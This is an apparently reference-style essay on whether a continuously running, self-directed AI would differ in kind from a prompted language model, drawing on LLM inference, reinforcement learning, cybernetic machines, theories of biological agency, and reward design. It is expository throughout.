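# Would an AI that runs continuously and sets its own course be a different kind of system from one that waits for prompts?

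## What it means for an AI to wait for a prompt or to run on its own

A language model is a program that takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and continues it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that receive a conversation as their prompt. When no prompt arrives, a language model computes nothing. Animals, however, stay active without prompts, and people often describe living things as always running, moved by their own goals and learning as they go. They often describe the agents of reinforcement learning (RL) the same way. RL is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Would an AI that ran continuously and set its own course be a different kind of system from one that answers prompts, or the same kind with a timer attached?

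Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a recipe at noon and thanks it at six. The model does no work on that conversation in between. A thermostat in the same kitchen spends those hours comparing the temperature with a set point and switching the boiler on and off, and continues until somebody cuts the power. A program that has learned a board game through reinforcement learning picks a move whenever its turn comes and stops after the last move. A blackbird on the lawn looks for worms because it is hungry, leaves a bare patch, returns to a good one and watches for the cat, all without being asked. These four don't fit neatly on a single scale from passive to active, because the thermostat runs continuously while the far more capable game player stops when the game ends.

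### How a prompted model computes

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *FlowPrefill* (2026), a paper on how servers schedule this work, divides it into two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt, x₁ to xₙ, in parallel and predicts one further token, xₙ₊₁. In the second, called decode, the software appends that token to the sequence and runs the model again to get xₙ₊₂, and so on, one token per pass. Each pass computes a probability distribution

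p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ; θ)

from which the software draws the next token. Here θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training fixed and that determine how the model responds. The run ends when the software draws a special stop token, at a position that, as *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) notes, nobody knows in advance. It can also end at a length limit set by whoever sent the request. So even a prompted model runs a loop, for some seconds or minutes, in which its own output becomes its next input.

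Afterwards the weights are unchanged, and the text remains if somebody saves it. Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, *Using the Messages API*, describes the service as stateless, meaning that the developer's software sends the whole conversation again with each new message. The six o'clock thank-you therefore reaches the model together with the noon exchange, and the model processes both from the beginning. A developer can also write Claude's earlier replies, and the model will continue from them as it would from real ones. A trial feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation so that the developer sends only the new part, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request.

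As a model works, it stores intermediate results for every token in the key-value cache, and some servers keep these results after the reply is finished. According to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), the serving program vLLM cuts each incoming prompt into blocks, of 16 tokens by default, and reuses the stored results for any blocks identical to ones it has already processed. It discards the least recently used results when space runs out. The cache holds what the model would compute again from the same text, so discarding it loses no information, though recomputing it takes time and money. The cache is therefore hardly a sign that the model carries on between messages.

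If a model's weights never change in use, anything it gains from experience has to reach it as text. *Memento-Skills* (2026) draws this conclusion and describes a system that keeps the weights frozen and stores written skills outside the model. For each task, software picks a relevant skill, the model carries it out, and the stored skills are revised based on the result.

A model also has to be told in text how much time has passed. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested how well models handle elapsed time in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*. They assembled 1,864 conversations in which an assistant had looked something up or carried out a request, and the user later asked a question whose answer might have changed since. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. Human raters judged whether the assistant should check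 again or answer directly, and the researchers kept the cases on which the raters were confident. Without timestamps, the models matched the human choice about as often as random guessing would (50% on the measure used). With timestamps in the text, no model did better than 65%. Models newer than those of 2025 may well use timestamps better, but no model can recover the length of a gap that the text doesn't mention.

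### The reinforcement learning loop

An RL agent sits in a loop with its environment, which may be a game, a machine or a simulation of one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the cycle. At step t the environment supplies a state Sₜ. The agent selects an action Aₜ according to its policy, the rule that turns what it has observed into what it does next. The environment then returns a reward Rₜ₊₁ and a new state Sₜ₊₁, and the cycle repeats:

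S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

Training pushes the policy toward actions that raise the total reward over time. In most systems, engineers write the reward, such as one point for a win and nothing otherwise. Researchers have also based rewards on an agent's own surprise or progress. Some tasks, such as cooling a data centre, have no natural end, unlike a game, which ends and resets.

The mathematics of this loop does not require a system that is always running. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues point out in *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) that in standard RL the environment stands still for as long as the agent needs to pick its action. This is roughly the reverse of a chatbot's situation, in which the world moves on while the model is inactive. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) dropped the assumption and gave the agent exactly one time step in which to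 choose. Muppidi and colleagues loosen that limit. Their environment advances at fixed intervals whatever the agent does, applying the action the agent has submitted by then or, if there is none, a default that usually amounts to doing nothing. In their Pac-Man, the ghosts keep moving while the program plans. The game's rewards and rules stay the same, but the agent is now a procedure that takes time to run while the game continues, rather than a function that can be evaluated with no time limit.

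An agent can also run in this loop with or without learning. During training, an algorithm adjusts the policy based on the rewards. Once the policy is good enough, engineers can stop adjusting it and just run it. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (2026) describes an example from CERN, the particle physics laboratory, where an agent learns to adjust how the Proton Synchrotron accelerator splits its beam. The agent trains on simulated data, in episodes of at most 100 steps. It then works on the real accelerator through the same interface, with beam measurements replacing the simulated samples.

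Most of the famous RL systems followed this pattern, which Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call train-then-fix. TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself and did not learn while competing. AlphaGo's policy stayed fixed while it beat Lee Sedol, as did OpenAI Five's while it beat the world champions of the video game Dota 2. So people who contrast a language model that is frozen in use with an RL agent that learns as it goes are often comparing one system in use with the other in training. A frozen policy that is switched off for a month will also play its next game exactly as it would have without the break.

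Behdin and colleagues criticize train-then-fix. They allow that some programs have nothing left to learn, such as the one that solved checkers in 2007, but they think most deployed agents face a world that changes and is too complex for any finite training phase to cover. Their exceptions to the pattern are two systems that keep learning in use, though both work on requests that arrive from outside. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers as they type, handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers use the programmers' reactions as a reward and release an updated version every hour and a half to two hours. The ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a system in 2021 that assigns drivers to passengers and updates its estimates from the outcomes in real time.

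A frozen policy and a frozen language model are mathematically similar, since each turns an input into a probability distribution over outputs. They differ in where the next input comes from. After an RL agent acts, the environment delivers the next state automatically, whereas a chatbot's next input comes when a person types. Ordinary software can take the person's place. This software, known as a harness, calls the model repeatedly, runs tools for it and stores its notes. *Calling LLMs*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, shows a short program that calls a model every morning at eight to summarise the previous day's articles, with no user present.

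### Five properties that "always on" runs together

Agents were hard to separate from other software even before language models. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and thereby affects what it will sense later. They admit that a thermostat meets this definition. They exclude a payroll program, partly because its output does not normally affect what it senses later and partly because it "runs once and then goes into a coma". A chatbot is harder to classify because it also stops after every reply, but its replies do shape what it reads next, since the user responds to them. Franklin and Graesser also mention a payroll program that called itself on a certain day of the month, much like the morning summariser, but they leave open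 whether it would be an agent.

Under their definition, every agent responds to its surroundings, controls its own actions, pursues goals and runs continuously. That combination made sense for robots and animals, but it gives little help with systems that have only some of these features. The breakdown below is this reference's own and separates five properties.

A system runs without interruption if its computation has no gaps while it is switched on. It is self-starting if it can begin work that no person or outside program has just requested, though a clock or a sensor may trigger the work. It has its own goals if its own states or choices, rather than someone else's assignment, determine what it pursues. This is stricter than Franklin and Graesser's definition, which includes goals that a designer built in. It is also the hardest property to apply, because one can argue that evolution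 assigned the blackbird its hunger much as an engineer assigns a reward. A system learns while running if experience in use changes how it later responds. It controls its own thinking if it determines what to compute and for how long.

| System | Runs without interruption | Self-starting | Own goals | Learns while running | Control over its own thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
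| Chatbot | No | No | No | No | Slight |
| Frozen game player | Acts at every step of a game | No | No | No | Usually none |
| Cursor Tab | No | No | No | Yes, in cycles of up to two hours | Slight |
| Language model on a daily timer | No | Yes | No | Only through saved text | Slight |
| Foraging animal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. The chatbot gets "slight" in the last column because its own output determines when a reply ends. The thermostat counts as self-starting because no one asks it to light the boiler, although one could argue that the falling temperature prompts it. Still, a system can clearly have some of these properties without the others, or without intelligence. The thermostat shares two of them with the blackbird and has little or no intelligence, while a frozen program that beats the world's best players may share none.

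The entry for the language model on a timer also depends on what counts as the system. The model by itself does nothing between calls, but the combination of model, harness and clock starts its own work. In Cloudflare's guide *Long-running agents*, "agent" refers to this combination, which "exists continuously but runs intermittently".

### What "a different kind of system" could mean

People who disagree about whether an always-on AI would be different in kind may be answering different questions. One question is whether the system computes in a different way. Muppidi and colleagues describe a step from a function to a procedure that runs while the world changes, which is a candidate for such a difference. Adding a timer seems a much weaker candidate, at least if the system is defined as the weights alone, because the timer doesn't change them.

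How a system behaves is a separate question, and knowing its mechanism does not settle it. A model that a timer starts every second might leave the same record of actions as a process that never pauses. The same model might also act quite differently after a harness has returned its output to it a thousand times than when it answers a single question, but experiments would have to establish whether it does.

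Safety arguments made for a chatbot may not apply to a system that runs on its own, because some of their premises depend on how people use the chatbot. Two such premises are that a person reads each answer before anything happens in the world, and that the system in use is the one that was tested. Lyft's matching system made the second premise harder to rely on because it kept changing after its release, even though it only ever responded to ride requests. Its developers, quoted by Behdin and colleagues, wrote, "Trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive trials before using it everywhere. A language model on a timer still satisfies the second premise, because its weights stay fixed. But if its harness can also send emails or move money, it can act without anyone reading its output first.

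## Self-regulating machines and living organisms, 1948 to 2009

Researchers built machines that acted without waiting for instructions long before language models existed. In the late 1940s two scientists working in Britain, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby and the physiologist William Grey Walter, built devices from war-surplus parts to show how simple mechanisms might produce animal-like behaviour. They worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in both machines and living things. Both men contrasted their devices with the computers of the day. Ashby said in Time's *The Thinking Machine* that calculating machines "merely take orders and act upon them". Walter wrote in notes of about 1960 that his robot was unlike a typewriter or computer "that waits for a human being to operate it"; Holland prints the notes in full in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003).

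### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby completed his machine, the homeostat, in March 1948. According to Battle, in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, it had four identical units, each with a magnet and needle suspended above four coils. Current from the other three units and from the unit itself flowed through the coils and pushed the needle to one side or the other. Each unit also had a vane in a trough of water. With the vane in the middle the unit sent out no current, as Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, explains, and with the vane anywhere else it disturbed its neighbours. Ashby described the movement of unit i with the equation

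ẍᵢ = h Σₖ aᵢₖxₖ − jẋᵢ

where xᵢ is the unit's output, aᵢₖ is the strength and direction of unit k's effect on it, h scales the pull of the coils and j is the drag on the needle. With some sets of weights aᵢₖ the needles settle after a push. With others each movement provokes a larger one until the needles jam at their limits.

A second feedback loop changed the weights. Ashby used the term "essential variables" for quantities, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits for an organism to survive. When an essential variable of the homeostat left its limits, a stepping switch gave the unit new settings from a table of random numbers. According to Strix Research's retelling of Ashby's account, each of the four switches had 25 positions, which allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. The switches kept stepping until a combination brought the needles back within limits, and the machine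 then kept those settings. Ashby called this ultrastability.

Ashby's book *Design for a Brain* (1952) illustrates the idea with an automatic pilot. Suppose a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot the wrong way round to the ailerons, the flaps that control the plane's roll. After a small disturbance, the autopilot increases the roll and never corrects it. A homeostat would also make things worse at first, but the growing deviation would trip its switches, changing its settings until one levelled the plane. Ashby also tested the homeostat with complications he had not thought of when he built it. He joined two of its magnets with a glass fibre so they had to move together. The homeostat became unstable, went through new settings and settled. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, because the new setting worked only with the fibre in place.

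Ashby thought that animals adapt in this way. His first example was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that the biologist Jennings had exposed to a cloud of carmine grains. The animal bent aside, then reversed the beating of its cilia, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. Ashby concluded that aimless change can lead to adaptation, provided that some process rejects the bad and retains the good. *Stentor* resembles the homeostat less closely than he suggested, since it usually went through its reactions in a set order and the homeostat's settings were random. He also had to assume that the animal contained something equivalent to the homeostat's switches.

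Of the five properties, the homeostat clearly had uninterrupted running. It was self-starting only in the way that a thermostat is. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* notes that it responded to disturbances and came to rest once its variables were back within limits. It learned while running, since a new wiring changed its later responses, but its only memory was its current switch positions. Its goals were not its own, because Ashby chose the limits, and its only control over its own processing was to end a search that had succeeded.

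Battle later put a two-unit version on wheels, with the brightness of a lamp as its main essential variable. Many of the stable solutions were ones Battle calls degenerate, in which the robot just spun on the spot. Staying in one place is often the easiest way to keep the light constant, so a machine can keep a variable within limits without doing very much. In a more interesting solution, the robot drove backwards around the lamp about once every 6.7 seconds.

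### Walter's tortoises

Walter's tortoises were three-wheeled robots under a loose shell. He showed the first two, Elmer and Elsie, to the press in 1949, and six more followed in 1951. *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) lists two receptors (a photocell and a touch switch), two "nerve cells" (vacuum tubes) and two effectors (a driving motor and a steering motor).

In the dark, the steering motor ran at full speed and the driving motor at half speed. The front wheel and the photocell turned together, and the tortoise moved across the floor in loops. When the photocell picked up a moderate light, the steering stopped and the driving motor went to full speed, which sent the tortoise roughly toward the light. If it drifted off the beam, the steering restarted and brought it closer to the right heading. A very bright light restarted the steering at half speed, so the tortoise veered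 away. When the shell touched an obstacle, a switch connected the amplifier's output back to its input. The circuit then oscillated about once a second, and the tortoise alternately turned and pushed until it came free. It did not respond to light during that time.

This circuit contained no plan, but the tortoise's behavior could look like decision-making. A tortoise halfway between two equal lamps did not get stuck, because its rotating photocell caught one lamp before the other. It went to that lamp first and later to the other. Walter described this as free will "in the sense of unpredictability". Holland, who studied the surviving photographs, could not explain part of the path, a long run toward the second candle with no light in the right position to cause it.

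Recharging depended on the amplifiers weakening as the batteries ran down, so that a lamp bright enough to repel a freshly charged tortoise no longer did so. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a charger inside a hutch. A tortoise with a low battery was meant to drive in, stay connected to the charger until the battery was full, and then leave when the lamp repelled it again. Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* describes this as what the tortoises did, but Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever worked. In the one surviving film of Elmer and Elsie, somebody had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering for the run to the hutch. Walter himself admitted that most of the machines, left to themselves, "would perish by the wayside". The lamp set the original hutch on fire, and the replacement had a lamp but never a charger.

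The tortoise has a better claim than the homeostat to starting its own activity, since it explored when nothing was disturbing it. It also ran continuously until its battery died. It could not learn, so Walter built a separate circuit, CORA, for that purpose. Boden explains in *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises* that a tortoise with CORA and a microphone would learn to approach at the sound of a whistle if someone repeatedly blew it just before a flash of light. The basic tortoise's only control over its own processing was a fixed rule that touch overrode light.

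The tortoise's goals are less straightforward. Walter wired in its attraction to moderate light, so that goal was assigned, but its battery level changed what it approached, which is at least roughly how hunger works. However, a flat battery was a problem mainly for the people who wanted the tortoise to move, because the machine only stopped and a fresh battery would start it again.

### Autopoiesis and the living cell

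In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a form of organization that neither machine had. They called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) summarises their definition of an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components, which continuously regenerate the network and mark it off as a distinct unit.

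The standard example is a living cell. Chemical reactions inside the cell make the molecules of its membrane, which holds the reacting chemicals together and regulates what passes in and out. Without the membrane, most of the reactions would die away, so the process makes something it needs in order to continue. By contrast, a tortoise's motors did not build its photocell, and the current in a homeostat did not maintain its coils.

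A cell lasts only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself, so some conditions help it continue and others destroy it. Food is good for the cell and poison is bad for it, whether or not a biologist is there to judge. A cold room is bad for the people who set the thermostat, but does no comparable harm to the thermostat itself. Later writers in this tradition use the term "precariousness" to mean that a cell's processes stop or run down once the rest of the network no longer supports them.

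The philosopher and cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that a system could in theory meet Maturana and Varela's definition by producing itself, yet have no means of compensating when conditions got worse. He added a requirement called adaptivity, the capacity of a system to regulate its own behaviour to keep existing under unfavourable conditions. On his account, self-production is all or nothing, while adaptivity comes in degrees. The homeostat had roughly the opposite deficiency, because it compensated when a variable left its limits but did not depend on those limits for its existence.

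### Robots without a central plan, and programs that keep running

Interest in machines like Walter's revived in the 1980s. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built robots by stacking simple layers of control. They had no central planner to model the surroundings and choose an action before the robot acted. Franklin and Graesser describe his robot Herbert as controlled jointly by its layers, each of which senses and acts to perform its own task. Boden finds much the same scheme in Walter's notes on the tortoise, where some reflexes take precedence over others. For instance, obstacle avoidance interrupted the tortoise's approach to a light, but it also cleared the way and helped the tortoise reach the light.

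Franklin and colleagues used the same design in software, in a program called Sumpy that ran in a computer's file system. It had four parts. One wandered through the files, one compressed them, one made backups and one put Sumpy to sleep when the computer was busy. Each part ran continuously and had its own simple task, and the parts barely communicated. Sumpy could find work without a user's request and could also stop working, but only because its programmers had written a part for each.

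Programs like this one led Franklin and Graesser to ask how an agent differs from any other program. In their leading 1995 textbook, Russell and Norvig had defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser objected that if receiving input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting, every program qualifies. Their stricter definition excludes a payroll program but still includes a thermostat, because switching on the boiler changes the temperature the thermostat measures next.

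Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on its surroundings. On their account, a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a dark room, because it cannot sense anything there. Similarly, they say that a spell checker a user calls up to check a document is typically not an agent, while one that corrected mistakes as the user typed might well be. Both checkers could use the same dictionary and rules. The second differs in running continuously and affecting its later input, and a programmer could add both features in an afternoon. Requiring an agenda makes the definition only slightly stricter, since a built-in goal satisfies it.

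### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde complained that most such definitions take words like "sensing", "action" and "goal" for granted. They wanted a definition that would say what kind of organization makes something an individual with goals. An agent has to meet all three of their conditions, and their clearest example is a bacterium that swims toward food.

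The condition of individuality requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A gas in a container does not meet it, because the container sets the gas's limits. Robots usually count as individuals only because a frame holds their parts together and the whole is useful to somebody. A bacterium produces its own membrane and the chemistry inside it, so its boundary does not depend on where an observer draws it. More formally, Barandiaran and colleagues require a network in which every process depends on at least one other and makes at least one other possible, so that any process would run down if isolated from the rest.

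Interactional asymmetry, the next condition, means that the system is an active source of what passes between it and its environment. It proved hard to define. Barandiaran and colleagues considered measuring who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. They also considered statistical measures of influence. A person who dives off a cliff and one who falls off it, however, go through nearly the same physical events except for a split second at the start. Their solution was to describe system and environment as two coupled processes:

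dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

S is the state of the system, E the state of the environment and Q the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. So far the two are on equal terms. The asymmetry comes from a further equation,

Δp = H(S)

which holds only for limited periods. It states that the system's own state changes p, some part of the conditions Q. For the diver, p changes with the push of the legs that exchanges solid ground for free fall. For the bacterium, p can be how often its flagella, the rotating filaments that drive it, reverse direction. When the concentration of sugar rises, reversals become rarer and the bacterium keeps going. When the concentration falls, they become more frequent and it sets off in new directions. It has no map of the gradient and registers only a succession of stronger and weaker concentrations. A cell that merely takes in water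 by passive osmosis does not meet the condition, because nothing in its organization regulates the flow. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that it is often the modeller's choice whether to treat something as a condition like p or as just another variable, so the line is less objective than they would like.

The normativity condition requires a system to regulate its activity according to a norm of its own, by which it can succeed or fail. Planets do not meet this condition, because they cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease originate in that person's body but serve no norm, so they are not actions. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets a need set by the kitten's own body, but the mother does the acting. The bacterium has the need and also does the acting. Sugar feeds the reactions that rebuild it, so swimming up the gradient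 helps keep it alive, and it would die if it swam the wrong way for long enough.

This example works partly because Barandiaran and colleagues specified a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. They leave open how to interpret useful behaviour produced by a mechanism that works independently of the rest of the organism, such as a reflex. If a bacterium swam toward sugar the same way whether it was starving or well fed, its swimming would look more like the tortoise's attraction to light, except that natural selection rather than Walter would have produced it.

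The conditions exclude the thermostat, the homeostat and the tortoise, however long they run. Barandiaran and colleagues advise against treating a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms set from outside, for example by optimizing an externally fixed function. Critics of language models later took up this point. Barandiaran and colleagues consider life sufficient for agency but not necessary, and suggest that a network of habits, or of patterns in a nervous system, might maintain itself much as a living thing does.

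Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, conclude that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own, and that any agency they appear to have reflects the people who made them. They base this on the precariousness of organisms and on organisms' long history of reproduction. The argument from history is hard to apply to a machine that does not yet exist. Tomczyk expects an artificial autonomous system, if anyone ever creates one, to function just like a living organism without being biologically alive.

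Researchers also dispute whether even bacteria have goals of their own. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argued in 2025 that biological agency is a concept without a research program. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) that natural selection already explains why organisms pursue ends, and that the claim that they devise those ends themselves is untestable. The biologist Sonia Sultan replied that agency in her sense is physical and testable and requires no conscious desire. DiFrisco's objection only partly applies to the 2009 definition, because researchers can check whether a system's processes sustain one another and whether its behaviour helps to keep them going. They cannot check in the same way whether this makes the outcome good "for" the bacterium, so DiFrisco could accept all of the chemistry and still regard "good for" as a manner of speaking.

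We can distinguish continuous activity from having a stake in one's own survival without settling that dispute. Walter produced continuous activity with two vacuum tubes and two motors. His recharging hutch was an attempt at something like a stake in survival, as are the budgets that some language-model agents have more recently needed to keep running, but a flat battery does not damage the machine around it. Two of the tortoises from 1951 are still intact in museum collections after decades without power. An active bacterium that runs out of food, by contrast, eventually loses the chemistry that holds it together.

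## Reinforcement learning agents, 1980s to 2010s: unending tasks and rewards from within

Walter's tortoise approached a light because Walter had wired it to. Reinforcement learning (RL), which took shape in the 1980s, removes most of this wiring and lets the program learn which actions bring reward. How well RL agents fit their reputation for always running and pursuing their own goals depends on the period over which the agent adds up its reward and on where the reward comes from, which are separate design decisions.

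### How an agent adds up its reward

Researchers call one run of a task that ends, such as a game of backgammon, an episode. The natural quantity to maximise is the sum of the rewards over the n steps that remain, known as the return:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

Other tasks have no last step. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, give the examples of routing internet packets and managing a warehouse's stock. In a continuing task like these, the plain sum can grow without limit. An agent that earns 1 per step forever and an agent that earns 2 per step forever both collect an infinite total, so the sum cannot rank them. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay:

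G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an income of 1 per step forever adds up to 10. The alternative is to maximise the average reward per step over the long run:

r̄ = lim (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)/n as n → ∞

(strictly, the expected value of that average, since both the agent and its surroundings may behave randomly).

Suppose an agent can make an investment that costs 5 now and yields 1 at every later step. If only two steps remain, the investment returns −5 + 1 + 1 = −3, and the agent should refuse it. In a continuing task with discount factor γ = 0.9, the later payments are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, so the investment returns 9 − 5 = 4, and the agent should accept it.

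This change comes from the second agent's longer horizon, not from the fact that it never stops. An agent with 100 steps left also gains by investing, since it comes out 95 ahead. An agent that runs forever with γ = 0.8 should refuse, because it values the endless rewards at only 4. The break-even point is five remaining steps in the episodic case and γ = 5/6 in the continuing one. An agent that cared only about average reward would give up five million as readily as 5 for the same stream of rewards, because any one-off loss shrinks to nothing when averaged over endless steps.

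Whether a task counts as unending is also partly the engineer's choice. In a standard exercise, a program pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole balanced on top. The engineer can give +1 for every step the pole stays up and treat each attempt as an episode. Or the engineer can give −1 for every fall, discount later rewards, and treat all the attempts as one continuing task. The cart, pole and motor are the same in both versions, and in both the program does best by keeping the pole up as long as possible.

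The choice of objective matters more in large problems. According to Naik and colleagues, a policy is usually called optimal under discounting if it does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Such a policy exists when a program can store a separate choice for each state. A neural network cannot represent every policy, and those it can represent may each do better from some states and worse from others, so that none is optimal by this definition. Ranking policies by their return from the starting state would solve this, but an agent in a continuing task may never see that state again.

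Naik and colleagues also describe a task with a single choice, between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 after five steps. With common algorithms, the agent takes the first when γ is low and the second when γ is high, so the engineer changes which problem the agent solves by setting γ. For any task there is a value of γ above which the same behaviour is best under both discounting and average reward. But that value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the engineer does not know beforehand, and most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend average reward. Most of the field did not follow them. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) still describes discounting as widespread, though often ill-suited to continuing tasks. An RL agent on an unending task therefore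 usually behaves as if only the near future mattered, roughly the next 10 steps with γ = 0.9 and the next 100 with γ = 0.99.

### Famous agents that reset, waited and stopped learning

Most of the celebrated RL systems did not face unending tasks. TD-Gammon, AlphaGo and OpenAI Five were frozen in use, and they also trained on games that ended and reset. Each computed a move when the next state of the game arrived. Behdin and colleagues add GT Sophy, which outperformed professional drivers in the racing game Gran Turismo, a system that steered balloons in the stratosphere, and another that controlled the plasma in a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor.

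The wind never resets, so a balloon's controller has something to respond to for as long as the balloon flies. Engineers trained the policy beforehand and held it fixed, so it would respond to the same readings in the same way on the last day of a flight as on the first. The controller comes much closer than AlphaGo to running without interruption but, like AlphaGo, it doesn't learn in use.

### Learning that has no finishing line

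Researchers who wanted agents to keep learning first had to say what stopping would mean. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call a problem one of continual RL if "the best agents never stop learning". To make this precise, they start with a set of fixed behaviours, which they call a basis. It might contain every policy that a certain neural network can express, one for each setting of its weights. A learning rule then selects a member of the basis after each new experience. Write λ for the agent, h for everything it has done and observed so far, and b for a member of the basis. The agent has stopped learning if, from some history h onward,

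λ(hh′) = b(hh′) for every continuation h′

A continual learner never settles permanently on one fixed behaviour. A problem belongs to continual reinforcement learning when all of its best agents are continual learners.

Abel and colleagues' experiment used ten small mazes on the same grid, with walls and rewards in different places. At every step the maze had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, and the agent was not told when it did. The experiment compared two versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. One version always moved its estimates a tenth of the way toward the latest result. The other made smaller and smaller adjustments until they reached zero, which is sensible if the maze never changes. Over 250 runs, the version that kept adjusting earned more reward on average, which they call unsurprising.

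Continuing to learn can help an agent even when its environment's rules stay the same. Behdin and colleagues cite 2007 work by Richard Sutton and others in which an agent that kept adjusting did better in such an environment than one that converged, because the agent's observations did not reveal the environment's full state. They also report their own experiment with a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. As friction builds up, a fixed policy fails, while a learner that keeps adapting maintains its performance.

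A continual learner does not have to be always on. The definition is based on steps rather than seconds, so someone could switch the maze program off for a month between two steps and it would still be a continual learner. It also does not need goals of its own, since each maze came with its rewards in place.

Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, a continual RL problem stops being one under a different choice of basis, which matters for any claim about differences in kind. A chatbot with frozen weights has stopped learning if the basis is the set of possible weight settings. But if the basis is the set of rules that respond only to the latest message, the same chatbot may never settle on one, because the growing conversation keeps changing how it responds. Abel and colleagues argue that any definition of learning probably needs some arbitrary reference point, and that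 in practice the available hardware and network design narrow the choice. This seems a fair answer for an engineer who has already chosen a network, but it helps less in deciding whether two systems built on different principles both learn. Behdin and colleagues, who want deployed agents to keep learning, treat it as an open question how far text in a limited context can provide that learning.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the field came to treat learning as a search that ends when it finds a solution, and that its mathematics encouraged this. The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next. Every such process has at least one optimal policy that never needs to change, so an agent that has found one has nothing left to learn. They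 would rather treat learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving and need never reach a final solution. They admit that without a solution, it is unclear how to measure an agent's progress.

Their other two targets bear on what kind of system an RL agent is. One is the field's habit of modelling environments in more detail than agents. The Markov decision process is a standard model of the agent's environment, but there is no agreed model of the agent itself. The other is the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number. They concede that "dogma" is a harsh word for something proposed as a hypothesis. The hypothesis holds only for preferences that satisfy five conditions, one of which is that any two outcomes can be compared. A person may be unable to compare the value of a walk on the beach with that of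 breakfast, but a reward function has to score both on the same scale. Expressing a goal as a reward therefore limits what the goal can be.

### Curiosity as a reward

Even when a goal fits into a single reward number, someone or something has to produce that number. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) points out that RL theory doesn't specify the source or nature of rewards. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed computing the reward from the agent's own predictions rather than from success at a task. Researchers call this an intrinsic reward, which *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as one computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime.

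In the simplest version, the agent has a model f that predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of the model's mistake:

rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the current observation, aₜ the action, and φ a function that turns the next observation, such as a screen image, into a shorter list of numbers. The model trains on every result, so familiar events bring less and less reward and the agent turns to new ones. With curiosity as its only reward, the agent in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) crossed much of the first level of the video game Super Mario Bros.

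In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues tried the same idea in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They used game scores only to measure the agents' performance, not to train them. In 75% of the Atari games, the better version of the curious agent scored more points than an agent that acted at random. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the patterns of remaining bricks become more complicated and harder to predict as play goes on, so the agent earned curiosity reward by knocking out bricks, which also earned points.

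Beating random play is a weak test, and in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do even worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers, like architects and gardeners, are good at using new sights to guide people through a space. If so, the agents succeeded partly because designers had put the points where the new sights were.

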